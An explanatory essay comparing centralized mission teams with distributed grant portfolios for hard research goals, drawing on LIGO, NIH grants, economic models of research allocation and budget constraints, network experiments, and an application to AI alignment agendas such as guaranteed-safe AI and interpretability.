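# Centralized mission teams versus distributed grant portfolios for hard research goals

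## What mission teams and grant portfolios are

A funder with a hard research goal can build one mission team, with a single leadership and a technical target, or spread the money across a portfolio of grants to independent groups that each follow their own judgment. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that people have debated this choice for a "long, long" time. Advocates of the single team usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, while advocates of spreading the money cite discoveries that no planner had asked for. Funders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, now face the same choice.

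### Three structures

A *mission team* is one organization with a single leadership, budget and stated technical goal, whose staff work on parts of the same result. One example is LIGO Laboratory, which runs the two American observatories that first detected gravitational waves in 2015. Under its charter for 2019 to 2023 (LIGO Laboratory, 2018), one directorate runs both observatories and the supporting groups at Caltech and MIT. The laboratory operates under one agreement between the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Caltech, and Caltech passes MIT its share of the funding. The goal is for the detectors, at full sensitivity, to register mergers of neutron-star pairs out to an average distance of 172 megaparsecs, about 560 million light-years. Focused research organizations are smaller mission teams. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes them as nonprofits structured like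 start-ups.

A *grant portfolio* is a set of awards to independent groups that choose their own methods and do not have to combine their results. The standard example is the R01, the project grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) defines a grant as an upfront payment for research output that nobody can fully specify beforehand. In a research contract, by contrast, the funder states what it expects to receive, and with a prize, the funder pays only after someone succeeds.

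In a *directed program*, a program director sets the goal and separate outside groups do the work under contract or grant. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, made this hybrid famous, and ARPA-E applies it to energy technology. Before ARPA-E releases any money, the recipient must work with the agency's advisers to write a plan for bringing the technology to market. Goldstein and Kearney, whose study Azoulay and Li review, found in ARPA-E's internal data that staff often change projects after the award, especially their timelines. Poor performance prompted more of these changes than strong performance did.

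### Four questions that separate them

Mission teams and grant portfolios differ in who chooses the problem, who integrates the parts, how many independent attempts the money funds, and who can stop the work.

Applicants for an NIH R01 grant propose their own problem, although NIH publishes priorities. In a directed program, a program director picks the problem, and a mission team has its problem before most of the staff arrive. Letting researchers choose is useful when nobody can tell in advance which problem will matter. Azoulay and Li give the example of Ronald Rivest, a young MIT professor who held an NSF grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used it to develop the RSA cryptosystem, which later made secure internet commerce possible. A funder with a hard goal knows what result it wants, so part of the case for open-ended grants doesn't apply. But it often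 can't describe how to get there, or even write down a test for success, and a contract or a prize would need at least one of those.

Integration is the work of making separately produced parts function together. In a presentation on its history, LIGO (2016) says that the MIT and Caltech groups began with different working styles and priorities. It credits the project's success partly to the managers who made them a single team, and partly to a strong central laboratory that supplied engineering and management. In a grant portfolio, nobody is responsible for integration. Groups publish their results, and someone else may put them together later. By Azoulay and Li's account, the leukemia drug Gleevec came about this way. NIH-funded studies between the 1960s and the 1980s traced the disease to a mutation that makes a signaling molecule overactive, and the drug company Novartis then developed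 a compound to block it. This integration took decades, and no funder set its schedule.

A portfolio funds many attempts at a goal, while a mission team usually makes one. LIGO's two observatories count as one attempt because they operate together as a single detector, and a basic flaw in their shared design would have hurt both. A portfolio can also be less varied than its number of awards suggests. Twenty groups using the same method, for example, are far from independent. Azoulay and Li note that two applicants may have much the same idea, in which case a grant to one of them mostly changes who publishes first.

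A grant funder cannot ask for its money back when a project fails, so its main way to stop a project is to decline to renew the grant. Some funders are deliberately lenient about renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical scientists, supports its investigators for five years and then applies a lenient first review, so that they can risk failure. ARPA-style program staff can end a project early. A mission team's leaders can drop a component that does not work, but they have little reason to close the whole effort. Only the funder can do that, and it may then have no other work under way toward the goal.

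### Size, money and direction

Arguments about "big" and "small" science often mix up three quantities. *Team size* is the number of people working on one output, usually measured by counting authors. *Funding concentration* is the share of a budget that goes to the few largest recipients. *Central direction* is the degree to which one decision-maker chooses the problem, the method and the division of work. Walsh described the funder's dilemma to The Conversation as a choice between a lot of money for one large project and modest sums for many people working on different things. Those options differ in team size, funding concentration and the variety of problems all at once.

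LIGO shows why it helps to distinguish a project's directed team from its wider collaboration. The paper announcing gravitational waves had more than 1,000 authors, but many of them belonged to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, a separate body from the laboratory. González (2016), in *The LIGO Scientific Collaboration*, calls it "self-governing", with many hundreds of scientists in 16 countries. According to an early LIGO project presentation, this collaboration took shape only when construction was nearly finished. The directed part of the project was much smaller than the author list. Barry Barish, who arrived at LIGO in 1994 and led that part, recalled in CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020) that his first hard task was to make the project smaller by moving out people who were not going to contribute constructively.

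A small team can also be very tightly directed. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, the engineer Kelly Johnson and a hand-picked group designed and built the XP-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. Johnson's rules for such projects, which Lockheed Martin still publishes, give the manager "practically complete control" and limit staff to 10 to 25 percent of the normal number. The project is good evidence that tight direction doesn't require a large team. It is much weaker evidence that direction speeds up research, because the company is describing its own success and a fighter aircraft is a better-defined target than most research goals.

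Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002), in *The organization of scientific collaborations*, compared 53 collaborations between institutions in physics and neighboring sciences and sorted them into four types, ranging from bureaucratic to participatory. Particle physics, which has some of the largest experiments in science, was overwhelmingly participatory. They found that leadership was less centralized, and rules less formal, where the partners depended more on one another to collect data, analyze it and communicate results. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple argument for mission teams, that interdependent parts need someone in charge. The finding concerns data and publication, though, and a group that has to build an instrument to a specification may need stronger central control.

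Concentrating funding and centralizing direction are also separate choices. HHMI concentrates its support on what the blog Nintil calls "a narrow elite", yet leaves those scientists free to change course. In a directed program, one person can choose the goal while the money goes to many groups.

### Two agendas in AI alignment

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach that aims to produce a checkable proof, relative to a model of the world, that an AI system meets a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the approach into three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the modelers are unsure about. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides the proof or, failing that, a bound on the probability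 that the system violates the specification. For an AI system that designs drugs, the specification might cap how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would have to predict what the molecule does in the body, and the verifier would have to show that the system's proposals stay under the cap.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37 percent. The parts also have to fit together, because the specification can refer only to things that the world model represents. Integrating them is therefore a lot of work, which seems to favor a single team. But each part could be built in many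 ways, from hand-written models to learned ones, and the paper describes these as a portfolio of complementary efforts. ARIA, a British research agency, has taken a middle course by running *Safeguarded AI* as a directed program.

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. They look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept, and for *circuits*, the connected steps through which features produce an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposals.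 Single neurons make poor components because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once. To separate the features, researchers train a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

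All this is more expensive for frontier models, the most capable of their time. The dictionary method needs a separate network for every layer that researchers want to interpret, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce this loss but are more expensive. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), researchers can no longer trace the interactions between components by hand in models above roughly 70 billion parameters. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that many leading models are proprietary, so outsiders can't get the internal data they need, and that even open models are too large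 for most academic labs to experiment on. A university group can still publish a useful result about one circuit in a small model, but a full account of a frontier model may have a *minimum scale*, the smallest team or budget with a real chance of success, well above what an ordinary grant pays for.

### Why good evidence is scarce

The cleanest test would randomly assign many research goals to mission teams or grant portfolios of equal cost and count how many each structure reached. Funders almost never do this. Hard goals are few and expensive and can take decades, and a funder that cares about one will choose the structure that seems to suit it. Azoulay and Li advise funders to do so, using contracts where they can specify the deliverable and grants where they cannot. Mission teams therefore tend to receive problems that someone already understands well enough to divide up, and a better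 success rate might be due to the problems rather than the team structure. The bias can also work against teams, when a funder sets one up only after smaller groups have failed. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute told The Conversation that new ideas start with a few people and attract large teams once they have survived some scrutiny, so the size of a team may reflect the age of the idea.

The same selection problem affects studies of individual grants, because applicants who win funding were probably stronger to begin with and would have published more anyway. To address this, Azoulay and Li recommend either a lottery among applicants who pass a quality bar or a comparison of those just above and just below the funding cutoff. Some related experiments vary the terms of grants or the way funders award them, but they don't compare a portfolio with a team. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*,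 Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed US academics about hypothetical grants of randomized length and size. In their answers, longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, and both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. The British government's Metascience Unit has worked with real awards, and IFP, an American think tank, credits it with evidence on applicants reviewing one another and on partly random selection.

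The historical record also overrepresents successes. People study the Manhattan Project because the bomb worked, and LIGO's managers explain their methods to other scientists because LIGO detected gravitational waves. Few conferences invite the leaders of failed projects to explain theirs. The case for grants has the same weakness. Gleevec and RSA were successes, but Azoulay and Li acknowledge that many other projects from the same agencies failed outright or brought only incremental benefits. A fair comparison would need to count every mission team that funders started, including forgotten ones, and every portfolio that aimed at a comparable goal. Without such a count, researchers have to find cases where two differently organized efforts pursued the same goal, or else hold the goal fixed artificially. Economic models hold it fixed and change only who decides and who pays, but their results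 depend on assumptions about how research works.

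## Economic models of central and dispersed research

### How many attempts to fund

Suppose a funder splits a budget B equally among n teams and needs only one of them to succeed to reach its goal. A team with budget b succeeds with probability p(b). If the teams' outcomes are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p(B/n))ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p(B/n))ⁿ.

If one team with the whole budget has a 0.30 chance of success, ten teams with a tenth of the money each do better when each has a 0.05 chance, because the chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.40. They do worse when each has a 0.02 chance, which lowers that figure to 0.18. The two options are equal when each small team has a chance of about 0.035. This is slightly more than a tenth of 0.30 because more than one small team sometimes succeeds, and the extra successes add nothing.

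The choice depends on how quickly a team's chance of success falls as its budget shrinks. A mathematician with a tenth of the money may keep most of her chance of success, but a gravitational-wave detector can't work if only a tenth of it is built. A funder can sometimes support several teams even when the work has a minimum scale. If each team needs at least a fifth of the budget to make any progress, ten equally funded teams have no chance, but the funder can still pay for five. Five teams are more likely to produce a success than one as long as each has a chance of at least about 0.07. The funder has to fund a single team only when the minimum scale is more than half the budget.

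Splitting the work helps less when teams can fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten teams rely on the same untested assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each team still has a 0.05 chance of success overall, but that chance is 0.10 if the assumption holds and zero if it doesn't. The chance that at least one team succeeds then falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If the assumption has only a 35 percent chance of being true and each team's overall chance stays the same, it falls to 0.28, which is lower than the single team's chance. Groups can come to share assumptions because their members trained in the same places, because one review panel chose them all, or because they follow one another's results too closely. This last effect also appears in simulations of communication networks.

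The formula applies only to rival attempts at the same thing. If ten groups each build one component and the goal needs all ten, the probabilities multiply, so each added group lowers the chance of success. If each component has a 0.9 chance of working, all ten will work only 35 percent of the time, and fitting them together could still fail.

The teams in the formula are also interchangeable, whereas real groups often choose between methods that differ in promise. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who directs scientists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or guess and build physical models. If each scientist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and they never find the structure if only model-building works.

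Kitcher works out how the monarch should divide people between two methods by giving each method a return function, the chance that it delivers an answer when n people work on it. In his first version, this is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) for the better method, where p₁ is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. The worse method has the same form with a lower ceiling, p₂. He assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the monarch can add their chances. At the best division, an extra person would add as much to either method. This division puts some people on the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN, where N is the total number of people.

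For example, with 100 scientists, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.02, the chance of success is 0.52 if everyone works on the better method. Under Kitcher's formula, 67 people work on the better method and 33 on the worse one, which raises the chance to 0.59. If the chance of success rises much more slowly as people are added, say with k = 0.005, the condition fails and everyone should work on the better method.

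In that version the first few people on a method contribute the most. Kitcher also tried a curve with a critical mass, on which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined and then levels off. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its ceiling, the monarch can fully staff both and should do so. If one method would need the whole workforce or more, everyone should work on the better method. Between these cases, the best division depends on how close the two methods are in promise. A large enough minimum scale therefore reverses the argument for diversity, as it does in the simpler formula.

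Kitcher's ideal division of labor is one that a central planner makes, though people sometimes read his result as a case for independent groups. A mission team could keep a third of its staff on the second-best method if its leader were willing. Independent scientists need some other reason to spread out, and Kitcher suggests the hope of a prize. If everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive. In the example above, scientists seeking the prize would settle into a split of 91 and 9 between the two methods, with a 0.55 chance of success. This split achieves about half the gain that a central planner could get by dividing the work.

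Prize-seeking can fail altogether to draw researchers away from a popular method when the alternatives need a critical mass of people, because one person who switches achieves nothing alone. Kitcher proposes "a certain amount of local autocracy", in which laboratory directors can move a whole group at once. For a funder, this would mean a few grants large enough for a directed laboratory, an option between a single mission team and a wide spread of small awards.

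One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Kitcher replied that scientists have a rough sense of when a method has too many people or too few, and that his numbers idealize that sense. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) instead had simulated scientists explore to find out which approaches were fruitful. Some were followers, who built on others' work, and some were mavericks, who avoided it. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and a mixture of the two was ideal in many research domains. The case for diversity therefore holds even when the odds are unknown, though it no longer gives an exact division of scientists among methods.

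### How many people must approve

A funder also has to choose among proposals, and it will sometimes choose badly. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (discussion paper 1985, journal version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging evaluators who make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, the second evaluator sees only the projects that the first one accepts, so both must accept a project. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one evaluator rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it.

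Suppose two evaluators each accept a project with probability p and make their mistakes independently. A hierarchy, in which both must approve, accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and so accepts more good projects and more bad ones. If each evaluator accepts good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, the hierarchy accepts 64 percent of good projects and 9 percent of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 96 percent and 51 percent.

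The two structures treat a project differently only when the evaluators disagree about it. The polyarchy accepts every such project and the hierarchy rejects every one, so Sah and Stiglitz could compare the structures by asking whether projects with mixed reviews are worth funding on average. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals are good. The hierarchy funds about 6 good projects and 8 bad ones, and the polyarchy funds about 10 good and 46 bad. Before rounding, the polyarchy funds 3.2 more good projects and 37.8 more bad ones, so it is better only if a good project is worth about 12 times what a bad one costs. That is plausible when a failed project costs one modest grant and a success reaches a major goal, but much less plausible when each project requires a large team.

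A grant agency is a hierarchy, however many grants it makes, if every proposal must pass a review panel and then a council with a veto. Researchers get the benefit of a polyarchy when they can take a rejected idea to a second funder who judges it independently. A mission team is also partly a polyarchy if its section heads can each start a small project.

These results assume that evaluators apply the same standards in both systems. Sah and Stiglitz then let evaluators choose their own standards. In a polyarchy, an evaluator knows that nobody will check an acceptance and that others have already rejected some of the projects under review, so it makes sense to be stricter. Once evaluators adjust, it is no longer certain that a polyarchy accepts more good projects, or more bad ones.

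Letting evaluators adjust their standards can reverse the ranking of the two systems. With fixed standards, a worse pool of proposals counts against the polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz analyzed adjustable standards in a special case where good projects gain as much as bad ones lose and evaluators' errors follow a uniform distribution. In that case, the polyarchy does better exactly when fewer than half of the proposals are good. A poor pool makes evaluators in both systems stricter, and the polyarchy's second chance then lets through good projects that a strict evaluator rejected.

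The evaluators' independence matters as much here as the teams' independence did in the allocation formula. If both evaluators always made the same mistakes, a second opinion would change nothing, so the two systems would fund the same projects. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that the evaluators share little information. In the hierarchy, the first evaluator tells the second only that a project was approved, and in the polyarchy they don't communicate at all. Two evaluators who could share everything they knew would act more like one better-informed evaluator. Colleagues in a single organization may come closer to this than separate funders do, which is an advantage of central direction that the basic comparison leaves out.

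A follow-up, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), added committees, where a funder can also set how many votes a project needs. The best number of evaluators depends on what each extra evaluation costs. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examined the choice of managers rather than projects. It found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system, because the ability of the person at the top affects many other appointments, for better or worse. For a funder with a single mission team, a poor choice of leader is therefore another shared cause of failure.

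### Why a central funder struggles to stop

In the models so far, the funder decides once and waits for the result. In practice, it learns more as the work goes on and can stop paying. The economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they expected the state to cover their losses. He called this a *soft budget constraint*. The term now covers any case in which a funder cannot commit to stopping a failing project it has already invested in. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, tried to explain why the problem should be worse when one funder holds all the money.

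In one economic model, a project is either quick or slow, and both kinds need one unit of money per period. A quick project finishes in one period at a profit, while a slow one takes two periods and isn't worth the total cost. The project's leader knows which kind it is, but the funder finds out only after spending the first unit. The leader benefits personally if the project is completed and loses if the funder stops it halfway.

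Suppose a slow project costs 2 in total and returns 1.5. No funder would knowingly start it. But after the first period, the funder has already spent 1 and can get the return of 1.5 by spending 1 more. Stopping would lose 1 and finishing would lose only 0.5, so a sensible funder finishes the project. Leaders of slow projects can foresee this, so they apply. The funder ends up paying for projects it would have turned down had it known they were slow, even though each of its decisions was reasonable at the time.

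Now suppose there are two funders with one unit each. The first can't pay for the second period, so the leader of a slow project has to ask the other. The project's return depends on how carefully the first funder supervised it, which the second can't observe. The second funder will also want a share of the return, so the first gains less from careful supervision and does less of it. If this pushes the return on the second unit below 1, say to 0.9, nobody will pay to finish the project. Leaders of slow projects foresee that too and don't apply, so the dispersed system works better here.

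This result holds only if early termination hurts project leaders. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that if leaders gain even when their project is stopped, the threat of termination does not deter them from proposing slow projects, and both systems fund them. Academic research may often work this way, since a researcher whose grant ends early still keeps the salary, the equipment and any papers.

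A second assumption, that slow projects are bad, matters more for hard research goals. Dewatripont and Maskin also studied a version in which capable leaders can choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a slow one with a high profit. With many small funders, even capable leaders have trouble getting money for a second period, so they choose the quick project. With large funders, they choose the slow project, and its profits outweigh what the funders lose on bad projects. Both outcomes can sustain themselves, and everyone is at least as well off with large funders. A dispersed system would therefore tend to abandon a goal that takes 20 years and shows little at first.

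Qian and Xu extended the argument to research, where even the innovator does not know at the start whether a project is good. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) sets out the stages. An early research stage costs I₁ and reveals to the innovator, but not to the funder, whether the project is cheap or expensive to complete. Development then costs I₂, which finishes a cheap project, while an expensive one needs a further I₃. The expected revenue is larger than I₃ but smaller than the sum of all three costs, so an expensive project is not worth starting but is worth finishing once I₁ and I₂ have been spent.

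In a simple numerical example, every project costs 1 in the first stage and 3 in the second, expensive projects need a further 4, and expected revenue is 6. A cheap project therefore makes a profit of 2. With a single funder, an innovator who discovers that a project is expensive continues, knowing that the last 4 will be funded, and the project loses 2. With several funders, the innovator knows that the last 4 won't be funded and gives up after the first stage, so the loss is only 1. If 40 percent of projects are cheap, the dispersed system makes an average of 0.2 per project, while the central system loses 0.4, so the central funder would do better not to start.

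The central funder can instead screen projects harder beforehand, with expert panels and committee meetings, to make up for its inability to stop them later. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that this is a poor substitute because committees reject promising projects and cause delay. The loss is greatest when prior knowledge is weak, which makes screening unreliable, and the research stage is cheap, which makes trying a project and giving up a very good option that the central funder lacks. In the example, if the first stage cost 0.1 and development 3.9, an abandoned project would lose the dispersed system only 0.1, while the central funder would still lose 2. If the first stage cost nearly 2 and development a little over 2, the two systems would do about equally badly on expensive projects.

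In an earlier version, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, Qian and Xu (1992) summed up the problem as "too early to know" followed by "too late to stop". They also showed that a central funder may start fewer parallel projects, especially when projects are small and likely to fail. These are the conditions in which the allocation formula most favors many attempts. A dispersed system pays for more duplicated work, but its ability to drop bad projects can make up for that.

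Qian and Xu's main evidence is that centralized economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Maskin and Xu explain that the physical principles of aerospace were well understood from the start, so Soviet officials could screen projects in advance, whereas computer science was still new. The pattern fits this explanation, but the industries also differed in military priority, which is another possible reason the Soviet Union did better in some than in others.

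*Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) predicts that a large firm should do relatively predictable research in-house and share very uncertain research with outside partners, because joint funding helps it to stop bad projects. In the paper's data, drug companies with more research alliances also developed more new kinds of drug. This is only an association, and a company with better science probably attracts more partners. The paper also cites Kornai's list of 87 revolutionary innovations made during the life of the Soviet Union, of which 86 came from capitalist economies. However, capitalist and socialist economies differed in far more than how funders ended projects.

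A central funder can harden its own budget to some extent. In work by Berglöf and Roland that Maskin and Xu review, a bank drops bad projects when the new ones waiting for money are good enough, because rescuing a bad project would mean giving up a better one. A funder with strong alternatives waiting should therefore find it easier to stop a project than one that has put all its money into a single team. Stopping before most of the money is spent also helps, as when ARIA stopped a planned team in its Safeguarded AI program. A fixed end date helps much less, because a funder that would gain from an extension will be tempted to grant one.

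### When researchers should choose their own direction

After a funder has picked a project and decided to continue it, someone still has to choose what the researchers work on. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model research as a series of stages that must all succeed before anyone earns anything. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which moves the project forward with probability p, or an alternative strategy, which may be more interesting but does not advance the project. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α.

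Universities pay scientists a wage R and let them choose their research strategy. Firms require the practical strategy, which scientists who would prefer another dislike by an amount z. Nobody knows a scientist's preference in advance, so a firm must offer everyone R + (1 − α)z, where α is the probability that a scientist would choose the practical strategy. If completing the current stage is worth V and the practical strategy succeeds with probability p, a university expects αpV − R and a firm expects pV − R − (1 − α)z. The firm does better when pV is greater than z, meaning that the expected gain from the practical strategy exceeds the compensation a scientist needs for following it unwillingly.

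The value of completing a stage rises as the project nears its end, because fewer things can still go wrong. Direction is therefore worth paying for late in a project, while freedom is better early on. The table shows an example with a final payoff of 100, p = α = 0.5, z = 10 and R = 0. Each row uses the better result from the row above as the value of completing its stage.

| Stages left | Expected value if researchers choose | Expected value if a manager directs |
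|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −2.8 |

In this example, researchers should choose their own work until the last two stages, which a manager should direct. With four stages left, a project is worth starting if researchers have this freedom, but not if a manager directs them. Aghion and colleagues prove that switching from direction back to freedom is never best along a single line of research, even if the chance of success differs from stage to stage.

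They also show that taking control too early can reduce the chance of success. In one eight-stage example, the best plan leaves the first three stages to universities and succeeds with probability 0.078. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the earliest point at which it can make any profit, the probability falls to 0.044. The firm has to pay more per scientist, so it hires only about two for the second stage and has a 0.20 chance of completing it, compared with 0.50 in a university. The size of this gap depends heavily on their assumption that the university wage is zero, which lets the university hire without limit.

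In this version of the model, scientists have no better ideas than the manager, and freedom helps only because they accept lower pay in return for it. If they did not mind being directed, z would be zero and a manager should be in charge from the first day. Aghion and colleagues rely on Scott Stern's study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which suggests that scientists give up roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary for research freedom. They note that the average is probably higher, since people who would never work in a firm don't receive such offers. A mission team may face the opposite selection. If people join because they care about its goal, they will often prefer the practical strategy anyway, and the team can direct them for little extra pay.

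The manager also has to know which strategy is practical. Early in a hard problem, it may be that nobody knows this yet, and direction is then worth much less than the model implies. In an extension, Aghion and colleagues let a firm's manager put effort into finding out. The manager puts in more effort as the payoff gets closer, so firms become more controlling in the later stages.

Another extension lets the alternative strategy sometimes start new lines of research, which gives it a value of its own. The switch to directed research should then come later, because a firm ignores new lines that are too far from a payoff to cover its higher wages. As suggestive evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after going public. They concede that this is not a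 sharp test, and a company may also keep its core business simply because its original plan was good.

Aghion and colleagues mention firms such as 3M and Google that give researchers freedom one day a week, but doubt that this can replace universities, because the firm keeps the right to take the freedom back. A manager who learns which strategy is practical will want to impose it, whatever the firm said when it hired the scientist. Scientists will expect this and ask for higher pay. A mission team that wants open-ended early research at a lower wage would have the same problem, unless it leaves that work to groups it does not control.

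## Experiments on how closely researchers should be connected

Members of a mission team can see one another's results, including the failures, within days. Grant holders mostly learn about each other's work from papers and conferences, which come later and leave a lot out. Simulations from the 2000s predicted, counterintuitively, that faster sharing could do harm on difficult problems. Researchers have since tested this prediction on groups of people and, more recently, on groups of AI agents.

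### Why fast sharing might hurt

Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents who copied a contact's solution if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried to improve what they had. They compared a network in which every agent could see every other with one in which each agent saw only its neighbors. The sparser network did better in the long run, as Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) recount in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. When everyone can see the best solution so far, everyone copies it, and the group stops working on alternatives that might have become better with more time.

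Zollman (2007, 2010) reached a similar conclusion about scientists who use results to choose between rival theories. Suppose an old treatment works for 50 percent of patients and a new one for 55 percent. A scientist who tries the new treatment on ten patients has about a 26 percent chance of seeing fewer than five recoveries. If the whole field sees unlucky results like these at once, everyone may return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. When results spread slowly, some scientists keep testing the new treatment.

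Zollman used the term *transient diversity* for the useful condition in which a group keeps several ideas alive long enough to test them and then converges. A group can get it either by limiting what scientists hear from one another or by giving them very strong initial opinions. Zollman warns, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that doing both makes the diversity too stable and leads to a worse outcome than doing either alone.

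Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse networks have an advantage only when the problem is hard to learn about, because the options are almost equally good and data are scarce. Otherwise, connecting everyone does little harm and saves time. Early work on a hard research goal probably meets these conditions, but a funder can't check this in advance.

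### Experiments with people

Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a map for hidden payoffs over 15 rounds. Each player saw the choices and payoffs of three others. The experiment used eight networks, in which the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) uses data from 29 of these sessions and summarizes the original finding that groups with shorter average distances earned more, even on complex maps. Lazer and Friedman had predicted the opposite. Mason and Watts attributed the result to people copying one another partially and with errors, which kept the group exploring even as news of a good find spread.

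Derex and Boyd (2016), by contrast, found an advantage for partially connected groups. In their computer-based task, groups accumulated innovations step by step along different paths. Fully connected groups lost most of their diversity because players copied whoever was doing best. Partially connected groups of the same size kept different paths going, which let them reach complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

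Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three work on the traveling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Members saw each other's answers constantly in some groups, intermittently in others, and never in the rest. Constant contact raised the average quality of the answers but made groups less likely to find the best route. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as those with no contact, and their average was about as high as with constant contact.

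The human experiment closest to real research is probably Brackbill and Centola's data science competition. They report in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* that groups with slow, inefficient networks significantly outperformed those with efficient ones in every trial.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how people copy one another. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks and found that the copying rule determined which kind did better. Sparse networks performed better when agents copied their best-performing contact, while well-connected networks performed better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. A research field in which everyone rushes to the latest success is closer to the first rule.

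The tasks also had different kinds of good solutions. On Mason and Watts's maps, locations near a good one tended to be good too, so copying a good location imprecisely was a useful way to explore. In Derex and Boyd's task, a group that had moved entirely to one path no longer had what it needed from the other. Many hard research goals resemble Derex and Boyd's task because the final result combines methods that matured separately.

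The scoring method also affects which groups appear to do best. Mason and Watts added up payoffs over all the rounds, which favors a group that quickly moves everyone to a decent spot. A funder with a hard goal cares mostly about the best result at the end, and by that measure constant contact did worse in the route-finding experiment.

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that how closely people should be connected can differ within a single task. In their 16-person networks, dense clustering led people to gather more diverse information but propose less diverse theories. A mission team might therefore share its data and failed experiments immediately, but ask subgroups to interpret them separately for a while. A simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* also supports delaying imitation. If members worked on solutions jointly for at least one of ten rounds before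 they began copying, a fully connected group outperformed a chain-like one on both best and average results.

How closely researchers are connected is a separate choice from who directs them, so none of these arrangements requires independent grants. A mission team's leader can keep subgroups apart and bring them together every few months, and a grant program can hold frequent workshops.

### Teams of AI agents

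The AI agents in these experiments are language models that plan, run code and read the results on their own, often for hours. Experimenters can run the same team many times with different rules for sharing, which is rarely affordable with human scientists.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents that shared a workspace with the same number of agents working alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five solved 8.0 percent of games, against 2.2 percent for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as much generated text. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time.

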